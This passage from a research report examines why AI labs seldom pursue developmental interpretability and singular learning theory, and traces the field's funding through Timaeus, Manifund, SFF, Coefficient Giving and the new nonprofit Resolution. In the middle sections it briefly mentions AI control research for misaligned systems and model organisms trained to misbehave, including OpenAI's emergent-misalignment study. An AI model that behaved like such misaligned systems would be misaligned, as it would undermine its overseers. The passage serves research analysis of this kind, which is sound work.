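| Power-seeking, honesty and unlearning | 8 | 10% |
| Safety by design (alternatives to deep learning) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety, and control of untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Interpretability came second, so the labs were not neglecting it as a whole, but most of the work came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of the interpretability papers to the company, although they give the total as 17 in one place and 19 in another. They suggest that Anthropic's large share may reflect its own values and history more than any incentive that all AI companies share. None of their categories covers how networks develop during training, so the study can't show directly how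 much the labs studied this.

The count also missed some papers. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), said the count left out about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a broad definition, and two blog posts he considered as good as the short Anthropic updates in the dataset. Oscar Delaney replied that the papers' titles had no matching keywords and that the company's website did not link to them. Adding the five papers would raise interpretability's share to 28% and lower Anthropic's share of the interpretability papers to about half. Unpublished research is a bigger gap, and nobody outside the labs can correct for it.

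### Newer counts

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five companies and six American universities published up to March 2025. They found the companies increasingly concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release, a shift they attribute partly to commercial incentives. They say this broadly confirms the earlier findings, but their data include the papers Delaney and colleagues collected, so the confirmation is not independent.

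*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three major machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It found 2,328 safety papers, of which 657 (28%) were about interpretability, more than any other area. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. These figures leave out blog posts and preprints, where labs publish much of their interpretability work.

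Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, counted publications on the labs' own websites but did not separate kinds of safety research. One commenter argued that no public data could show how labs divide their effort, because the labs publish so little of their work on frontier models.

Outside assessors also see interpretability as a strength of at least one lab. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability. If prevention includes shaping what a model learns, it is closer to the aims of developmental interpretability than to those of most interpretability work at labs.

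The labs' choices are therefore easier to see within interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives rough staff numbers and known funders for each area in 2025:

| Area | Estimated full-time staff | Frontier labs named as funders |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (sparse autoencoders and related methods) | 50–100 | Frontier labs in general |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 50–100 | Anthropic |
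| Model diffing (comparing a model before and after fine-tuning) | 10–30 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Data attribution | 30–60 | None |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | 10–50 | None |

The funder lists are incomplete. For example, they name no lab under data attribution, although Anthropic had published its large study of influence functions in 2023. But they do show two labs funding model diffing, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning and is in effect a developmental study with two checkpoints. These labs seem interested in how training changes a model when the change happens in the stage that turns it into a product.

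### Reputation

Delaney and colleagues consider three incentives that might lead companies to do safety research: a better reputation, regulatory compliance, and more useful products. They apply these to interpretability in general but not to developmental interpretability, for which the incentives look weaker in some ways and stronger in others.

They expect interpretability to do little for a lab's reputation with customers, who rarely see it, but think impressive results help with hiring. Their example of promising work is a study that found features for ideas such as deception and unsafe code inside a language model, and changed the model's behaviour by turning them up or down. Anyone can understand a demonstration like that, whereas a graph of the LLC over a training run would impress far fewer people, mostly mathematicians, and would help with hiring only if the lab wanted more mathematicians.

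Research can also hurt a company's reputation. Delaney and colleagues point out that work on model organisms may give regulators evidence of danger, and that a company that knew about a hazard is more likely to be found negligent after an accident. A method that detects dangerous structure during training would create the same problem, because if it raised an alarm and the lab continued the run, there would be a record of that decision. But this risk applies to every kind of monitoring during training, including the early-warning system that OpenAI's researchers proposed, so it can't explain why labs would avoid SLT in particular.

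### Regulation

Several governments have considered requiring companies to explain decisions made with AI. Such rules could encourage some kinds of interpretability research, but developmental work seems a poor fit. Someone refused a loan needs to know what led the model to reject their application, and knowing when the relevant circuit formed during training would not tell them.

Rules about testing during training would be more relevant. Delaney and colleagues say it could become important to evaluate future models at checkpoints for signs of dangerous capabilities. In principle, a lab could use changes in the LLC to decide when to run those tests. But it could also run them at regular intervals, which requires no new theory. A regulator would probably want a measurement that two companies would calculate the same way, but LLC estimates can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the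 sampler's settings.

Delaney and colleagues suggest that labs could worry about progress in interpretability bringing forward burdensome rules that depend on it, which might even give them a reason to hold back. But if such rules are coming anyway, the lab that understands its models best will have an advantage.

### Usefulness

The commercial case for developmental interpretability is stronger, because labs spend enormous sums on training and the choice of data strongly affects the results. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared AI with early steam engines, which needed a science to prevent disasters. He presented SLT as a way to connect training data to the structures that form inside a model. A training team could use that connection to remove an unwanted behavior, as in the work on reward models, or to teach a skill with less data.

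Under the assumptions used earlier for a trillion-parameter model, training costs about $125 million and an LLC study of 154 checkpoints costs at most about $310,000, so the study would pay for itself if it made training 0.25% cheaper. But nobody has shown that an LLC study can save that much. SLT would also have to do better than the simpler methods labs already have for choosing data, such as training small models on different mixtures and comparing them.

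Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is an earlier example of a safety technique that spread because it was useful. Researchers originally developed it for safety reasons, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Improving human feedback is now the largest category in the table of lab papers.

Delaney and colleagues add that the benefits need to come soon, because techniques that still need years of research "would be less attractive to corporate decision-makers". They were writing about human feedback, not interpretability, and expected companies to prefer RLHF to more speculative ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. They made a similar point about safety by design, which they thought could conflict with companies' shorter-term priorities because it is long-term and foundational.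 The same reasoning would apply to a research programme that took about three years to go from its first agenda to a result on a reward model.

Companies have good reason not to publish methods that improve their models, because competitors could copy them. If a lab found that LLC measurements helped it choose training data, it might well keep the finding private. The lack of published work is therefore weakest as evidence of neglect where the research would help a lab most.

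### How well do incentives predict research?

Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on "control", which aims to prevent harm from an AI system even if it is misaligned, and knew of only one paper anywhere that used the term. They predicted that companies would take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. By 2025, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among those working on it, alongside Redwood Research, the nonprofit that had introduced it. Labs can therefore adopt an outside group's method quickly. Control had some advantages over SLT, though, because it required little new mathematics and researchers could test it on existing models straight away.

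The forecast for model organisms was less accurate. Delaney and colleagues expected this research to remain unattractive to most companies because it could damage their reputation and brought no immediate economic benefit, although they thought Anthropic might continue with it. OpenAI then trained models to misbehave to study emergent misalignment, and published the results. Such incentives can help explain why labs favour some research, but they do not determine what each team does. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of employees and managers, which may matter a great deal in companies whose founders were worried about AI risk.

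### The case from people who chose to stay outside

Resolution's founders are more critical. When they announced the organisation in June 2026, they described most of the labs' approaches to alignment as reactive, meaning that the methods work but nobody can predict whether or when they will fail. They also said that lab safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets", mostly empirical ones, and that urgent work pulls people away from the alternatives.

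Some of Resolution's founders know the labs well. Geoffrey Irving, who leads its research, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But they also have an interest in presenting labs as a poor place for theory, because Resolution is recruiting experienced theorists and engineers, many of whom could work at a lab instead. The founders offer no count of projects or staff to support their claim that lab research has narrowed. The available counts show several active areas, but counting by topic could miss a narrowing in method, since researchers can study many topics in the same empirical way.

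Resolution's founders acknowledge that people with close access to frontier models are best placed to work on some problems, and they do not claim that labs should do everything. They also acknowledge that joining a lab would have given them better access to models, stronger security and a view of how training is going. They worry that the same pull could affect Resolution, so they plan to make a portfolio of different bets part of its culture from the start, and to support and work with other independent organisations.

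They also think SLT might provide the "knobs" for training, by showing when and how to intervene, but not the right settings. For those, they look to scalable oversight, meaning methods such as debate for supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check. A lab could reasonably respond that a method for adjusting a model has limited use until someone knows what to adjust it towards. But labs already have working, if imperfect, ways to specify good behaviour, so they might get some benefit from better knobs sooner than Resolution would.

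There is also a good case for the labs' choices. They are responsible for models that millions of people already use, and only they can fix many of the problems in those models before release, while theorists can do much of their work elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues similarly think mechanistic interpretability suits universities because researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models. They also recommend that outside funders make different bets from the companies. On this view, the absence of SLT from labs could be a sensible division of labour. The arrangement works less well once a theory needs testing on a frontier model, because outsiders then depend on the labs for access.

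Commercial pressure may not be the main reason for impatience for research results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with no product to sell, was once a leading supporter of agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically. Delaney and colleagues report that it moved away from this work because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Like Google DeepMind's interpretability team, it worried that advanced AI would arrive first.

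### Comparison with other research programmes

Comparing developmental interpretability with similar programmes can show which of its features discourage labs from pursuing it. If the main obstacle is the need for checkpoints, theoretical work that does not need them should be more common at labs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on heuristic arguments, which are meant to explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict it without relying only on testing. If a model does something dangerous on one input in 10 million, a test with a million random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. ARC hopes to estimate such probabilities from the network's structure. This work can use a finished model, so it does not inherently require a series of checkpoints.

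Simplex, another nonprofit, uses computational mechanics, a theory of what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. For example, a machine might switch between two hidden states and print letters with different probabilities in each. The best way to predict the next letter is to track how likely each state is, given the letters so far. Researchers can look for those probabilities in the internal activity of a trained network. They could also follow how this representation forms during training, but the method doesn't require it.

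Both programmes are led by theory and based mainly outside the labs, even though neither depends on checkpoints. This counts against the checkpoint explanation and fits the view that labs avoid theory that will take a long time to become useful. It also fits the small-model explanation. Resolution describes Timaeus's agenda as one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory with practical applications in models with billions of parameters, which implies that most others have not done this. Labs may be waiting for all these agendas to produce results at scale.

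Research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to find out what a model "knows" even when its answers are false. It offers a closer comparison because theoretical and experimental work in this area share the same goal. ARC set out the problem in a theoretical report in 2021. Delaney and colleagues considered work of this kind too theoretical to appeal to most companies. But Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists Anthropic as a funder of the wider area, which includes experiments that look for a model's knowledge in its internal activity. This suggests that labs may think the question is worth studying but prefer to approach it through experiments.

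Debate is the main counterexample. Its supporters rely on complexity theory, and it has been a long-term project from the start. But Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 while they were at OpenAI, and Google was still funding work on it in 2025, so labs evidently support some theory. Where research happens may also depend on where the few people who care most about it decide to work, as the three researchers' later careers suggest. Christiano founded ARC, Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Irving took his interest in debate to DeepMind, UK AISI and now Resolution.

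Anthropic pursued influence functions even though they required difficult mathematics and a lot of computing, so these obstacles are less convincing as explanations for why labs rarely fund singular learning theory. Influence functions also had an advantage that the LLC lacks, because they are used to identify which training examples made a model produce a given output, something any training team might want to know.

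Anthropic's induction-head study completes the comparison, because it used many checkpoints without a new theory.

| Programme | Needs many checkpoints | Led by theory | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental interpretability with SLT | Yes | Yes | Nonprofit and universities |
| Heuristic arguments | No | Yes | Nonprofit |
| Computational mechanics | No | Yes | Nonprofit |
| Debate | No | Yes | Began in a lab |
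| Influence functions for large models | No | No | Lab and universities |
| Induction heads | Yes | No | Lab |

Among these six programmes, the need for checkpoints makes no difference to whether a programme began in a lab. Half of those that need them did (one of two), as did half of those that don't (two of four). Being led by theory seems to matter more, since only one of the four theory-led programmes began in a lab, compared with both of the others.

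But six cases are far too few to establish this. If three of the six programmes were assigned to labs at random, those three would include both of the programmes not led by theory one time in five. The programmes also share people and funders, and some of the labels are debatable. Influence functions, for example, rest on a good deal of statistical theory, and counting them as theory-led would leave induction heads as the only programme not led by theory.

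## Who has paid for the work

Developmental interpretability has relied mainly on philanthropy, with some funding from universities and the British government. Known grants before 2026 totalled a few million dollars. In 2026, one funder gave $160 million to an organisation that had absorbed Timaeus and planned to do a lot of work besides SLT.

### The first grants

In the summer of 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden posted a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. They wanted to spend six months testing whether their new agenda was viable, and they expected it to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years. They had applied to two other funders but had no other funding yet.

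Manifund gives experts it calls "regrantors" budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to spend on projects they choose. Four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, gave the project a total of $143,200, according to *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025). Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) dates the grants to August 2023. They account for nearly all of the $145,000 that Timaeus says it had when it started that October with a team of four.

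One of the four regrantors, Hubinger, works at a frontier lab, as head of alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. He had earlier mentored Hoogland in a training programme called MATS. He was spending Manifund's money, not Anthropic's. His opinion may have helped Timaeus more than his share of the money did. Hoogland told Richardson that other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and that he was "pretty sure" this helped Timaeus raise money later. Manifund (2025) likewise says that public comments from Hubinger and Kidd probably helped. Manifund uses this story to attract donors, so it has more reason to exaggerate than Hoogland did.

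The next large sum came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant table (SFF, 2023) lists $426,000 of his money for Timaeus, plus $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel process he also funded. It also lists $20,000 for the organisers of the SLT summit and $50,900 for a project called "Carroll Developmental Interpretability". These four sums are about 2.5% of the $21.29 million that the fund expected the round to distribute.

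Timaeus then grew quickly for a small nonprofit:

| Date | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4 | $145,000 to start with |
| Mid-2024 | 6.5 full-time equivalents | $800,000 raised since October 2023 |
| Early 2025 | 8, with up to 12 expected soon | About $2.5 million for 2025 |

Most of this funding paid for staff. In its largely unfunded 2024 proposal for safety applications, Timaeus budgeted $500,000 of the $670,000 for staff and $55,000 for computing. This suggests that salaries limited the work more than GPUs did, though a team working on frontier-sized models would need to spend more on computing.

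### Open Philanthropy in 2025

In January 2025 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) recommended two grants to Timaeus totalling $1,557,000. The one-sentence rationale on the Good Ventures website is that Timaeus wanted to use SLT to understand how training data and architecture determine the way models generalise, and that this "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". The grants were for general operating expenses, so they did not tie Timaeus to a particular application.

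If all of that money was for 2025, it covered about 62% of the year's budget. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) reports two grants from the same funder in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The $1.5 million is probably the January money. If the $2 million was separate, the funder gave about $3.5 million that year.

Even so, SLT's largest known funder, like the frontier labs, put most of its safety money into other work. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Timaeus received between 0.4% and 1% of that, depending on whether the $2 million is included.

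The number of people was small too. Shallow Review estimated that the wider area had 10 to 50 full-time staff in 2025. The eight people at Timaeus could have been between a sixth and four-fifths of that total, so the estimate doesn't show how much work went on elsewhere. The review's list of 12 publications is more informative. Five have Hoogland or Murfet as an author, and several of the others do not use SLT at all.

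### Universities and the British government

Grant totals leave out research that universities can pay for through salaries. Murfet and Susan Wei were at the University of Melbourne when they helped develop the LLC estimator and the studies of stages, and so was Edmund Lau, the estimator's lead author. When Murfet later gave up his tenured post to direct research at Timaeus, donors had to cover more of the cost. The Gradient Institute in Sydney also shared the cost of its joint projects with Timaeus.

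UK AISI, Timaeus's partner in the work on memorisation and stolen weights, also funded Timaeus. In the closing update on the 2024 proposal, Hoogland lists AISI among the sources that kept Timaeus going and says it funded the compression study on the Pythia models. By 2025, then, a government body was paying for SLT research, and it chose practical questions about evaluations and security.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

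In June 2026, people from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent. Four of its seven named founders came from Timaeus: Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The other three, Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI, where Irving was chief scientist.

They changed the name two weeks later, after learning that a friend had just started a formal verification company called Sequent. The new name, Resolution, comes partly from a method of proof in logic and partly from resolution of singularities, the algebraic procedure for calculating an LLC exactly.

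Resolution's founders planned to raise $100–150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving alone granted them up to $160 million, of which $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving calls it the largest AI safety grant it has ever made, and it equals up to 16% of the more than $1 billion that the funder expects to commit to this work in 2026.

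The grant gives the researchers more to spend. In 2025 Timaeus advertised salaries of $70,000 to $140,000 for researchers and engineers. A Resolution job notice on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists an operations role at $198,000 and describes an organisation growing to more than 60 staff in six months. Sixty people on that salary would cost about $12 million a year, so the base grant would last nine years if it paid for nothing else. Researchers may earn more, but a large part of the money is presumably for computing. Resolution wants to run small and medium-sized experiments and to use AI systems for much of the theoretical work, which takes a lot of computing.

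However, it has ruled out large training runs. This particularly affects developmental interpretability, because even with $160 million the researchers will not get their own checkpoints from a frontier model.

### How much of the $160 million is for SLT?

Neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving has announced what share of the funding will go to SLT. When Resolution launched, it listed five areas of interest: scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of model personas. Under learning theory, it included SLT, computational mechanics and other theories of deep learning. The founders said they would start with only some of the five areas, and that the final selection would depend on which research directors joined.

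Manifund credits 20% of the grant, or $32 million, to Timaeus. It uses this figure to argue that its first $143,000 grew 53-fold, as if it had bought shares in a startup. The 20% share assigns credit for the new organisation and is unrelated to how Resolution will spend the money. The "return" also measures only how much a later funder was willing to give, which is weak evidence that the research is correct or useful.

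If Resolution instead divided the money equally among the five areas, and then divided learning theory's share equally among its three kinds, SLT would get about $11 million, though nobody has proposed this. That would be more than four times Timaeus's budget for 2025, but it would probably be spread over several years. So SLT could be much better funded than before and still be a small part of Resolution.

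The portfolio has also kept growing. Gillen reports in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that five researchers have joined to continue the mathematical study of agency that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once led. Another notice on the *Opportunities Board* was for a philosopher. The $160 million is therefore less accurately described as money for developmental interpretability.

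Hoogland wrote in August 2026 that Timaeus "has now merged into Resolution". Resolution's research directors will report to Irving but have a good deal of freedom over hiring and the direction of their own areas, so the SLT researchers may keep working much as they did before. But they no longer have an organisation devoted to SLT, and outsiders can no longer estimate spending on SLT from one nonprofit's budget.

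### Money from labs and their staff

The closest a lab is known to have come to funding SLT with its own money is OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project, the research fund that AISI's alignment team ran. Timaeus received money from AISI, but Hoogland does not say it came from this fund, so there is no good evidence that OpenAI paid for any of Timaeus's work.

Labs have also run their own grant programmes. According to Manifund's account of its past successes, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants supported Neuronpedia, a set of open interpretability tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use. OpenAI was evidently willing to pay outsiders for interpretability work. Timaeus lists no such programme among its funders, but the list doesn't show whether it was turned down or never applied.

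Lab employees are a more likely source of funding than the labs themselves. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at labs, and that they had good judgement but little money they could easily give away. It expects them to have more, and in 2026 it asked them to pay for part of their own grant budgets. An employee who contributed could fund SLT even if their employer had no interest in it.

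Resolution hopes that the OpenAI Foundation, and people who become wealthy when Anthropic goes public, will bring "an enormous influx" of money into AI safety. Coefficient Giving is also planning for new donors, but says it is unclear how much they will give or when. The new money could make Resolution less dependent on one funder. But Resolution stayed outside the labs partly so that it could criticise them, and some of its donors' fortunes might then depend on how well those labs do.

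Labs have given the field some time and attention. Timaeus said in 2024 that it was collaborating with researchers at several universities and AI labs, which it did not name, and Richardson reports that the team gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. When Sequent launched, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 461* that organisations like it improve the chances of developing better alignment techniques while staying free to raise the alarm about labs. He did not announce any funding.

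### Why a philanthropist can take the risk

A philanthropic funder doesn't need any particular project to make money, or even to succeed. Suppose it makes 20 grants of $143,200, each with a 5% chance of leading to something important. There is about a 64% chance that at least one will, at a total cost of under $3 million. This may be an excellent use of money even though 19 of the 20 projects will typically fail.

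The first grant to the SLT researchers fits this reasoning. Richardson says that success meant finding out whether the agenda was worth pursuing, so a clear negative answer would also have counted as success. In its first progress report, Timaeus (2024) listed basic uncertainties about the programme, including whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities at a sufficient scale. A product team would rarely choose a tool with that question still open.

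In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd explained why he funded a different group. He wrote that some basic research is unlikely to succeed but might be critical if more conventional approaches to alignment fail, or if there turns out to be more time than he expects.

SFF's procedure also makes room for unusual projects. Several advisers each state how much they value giving more money to each applicant, then take turns allocating money through an algorithm. The fund says this generally favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over those that everyone likes. One enthusiastic adviser can therefore be enough for an agenda that depends on algebraic geometry, which might do badly in a committee that needs a consensus.

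These funders have tolerated delays as well as uncertainty. The 2023 proposal promised new techniques within two years, and the first result that a training team could readily try took about three, yet the grants kept getting larger. But Coefficient Giving says it now gives faster and in larger amounts mainly because very powerful AI could arrive within a few years. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Resolution likewise justifies its size by the need to move quickly.

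The agent foundations team is an exception. It joined Resolution even though Gillen thinks its work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. So a single philanthropic grant can support people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, which would be harder in a team that has to prepare the next model for release.

### Relying on one funder

Resolution depends on Coefficient Giving for all of its initial funding, and almost a third of the grant is conditional. If hiring goes badly or the organisation needs less computing than expected, it could lose up to $52 million. A change of strategy at Coefficient Giving would be more serious, because it would affect every research area at Resolution. Few other funders could fill the gap. SFF's entire round in late 2023, for example, was less than a fifth of Resolution's base grant.

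The field's funding was always less diversified than its list of funders suggests. By mid-2024, Timaeus had money from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and a fourth fund called AISTOF. But the Long-Term Future Fund got about 45% of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, according to Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023), and was trying to become more independent. SFF's 2023 table also lists about $760,000 from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund. Two donors therefore supplied money to several of these funders, and Timaeus might have struggled to replace them if both had lost interest in this kind of research.

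A dominant funder can also discourage others. Manifund describes a game of "funder chicken", in which each donor waits for someone else to pay to save its own money. A commenter on the post recalled reading that some SFF advisers are less likely to support a project if they think Coefficient Giving will. This is second-hand, but small donors who care about SLT do have an incentive to hold back. They now have little reason to give to Resolution, and may assume that it will support any promising SLT researcher elsewhere.

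Resolution may do some of that, because its grant includes a small budget for outside research. This would help researchers who don't want to join, but their money would ultimately come from the same source. Resolution also admits that it will compete with other organisations for a limited number of experienced researchers, and that it does not plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring. If most senior SLT researchers work there, students may find it harder to enter the field.

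The people involved often know one another's work. Jake Mendel, a co-author of the polygon study, now recommends grants at Coefficient Giving. The funder credits him with helping to recommend more than $70 million for Redwood Research, but does not say who handled the Resolution grant. Having someone on staff who understands SLT should help the funder judge the research. But in a field this small, a large grant is a less independent judgment of the theory than one from people with no connection to it.

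Resolution hopes to attract other donors after it has shown that AI systems can speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment. Those donors would be judging the whole organisation, and its SLT research could do well even if the automation disappoints. In 2025, Timaeus could ask donors to judge it on SLT alone, but the same researchers' funding may now depend partly on results in areas they do not work on.
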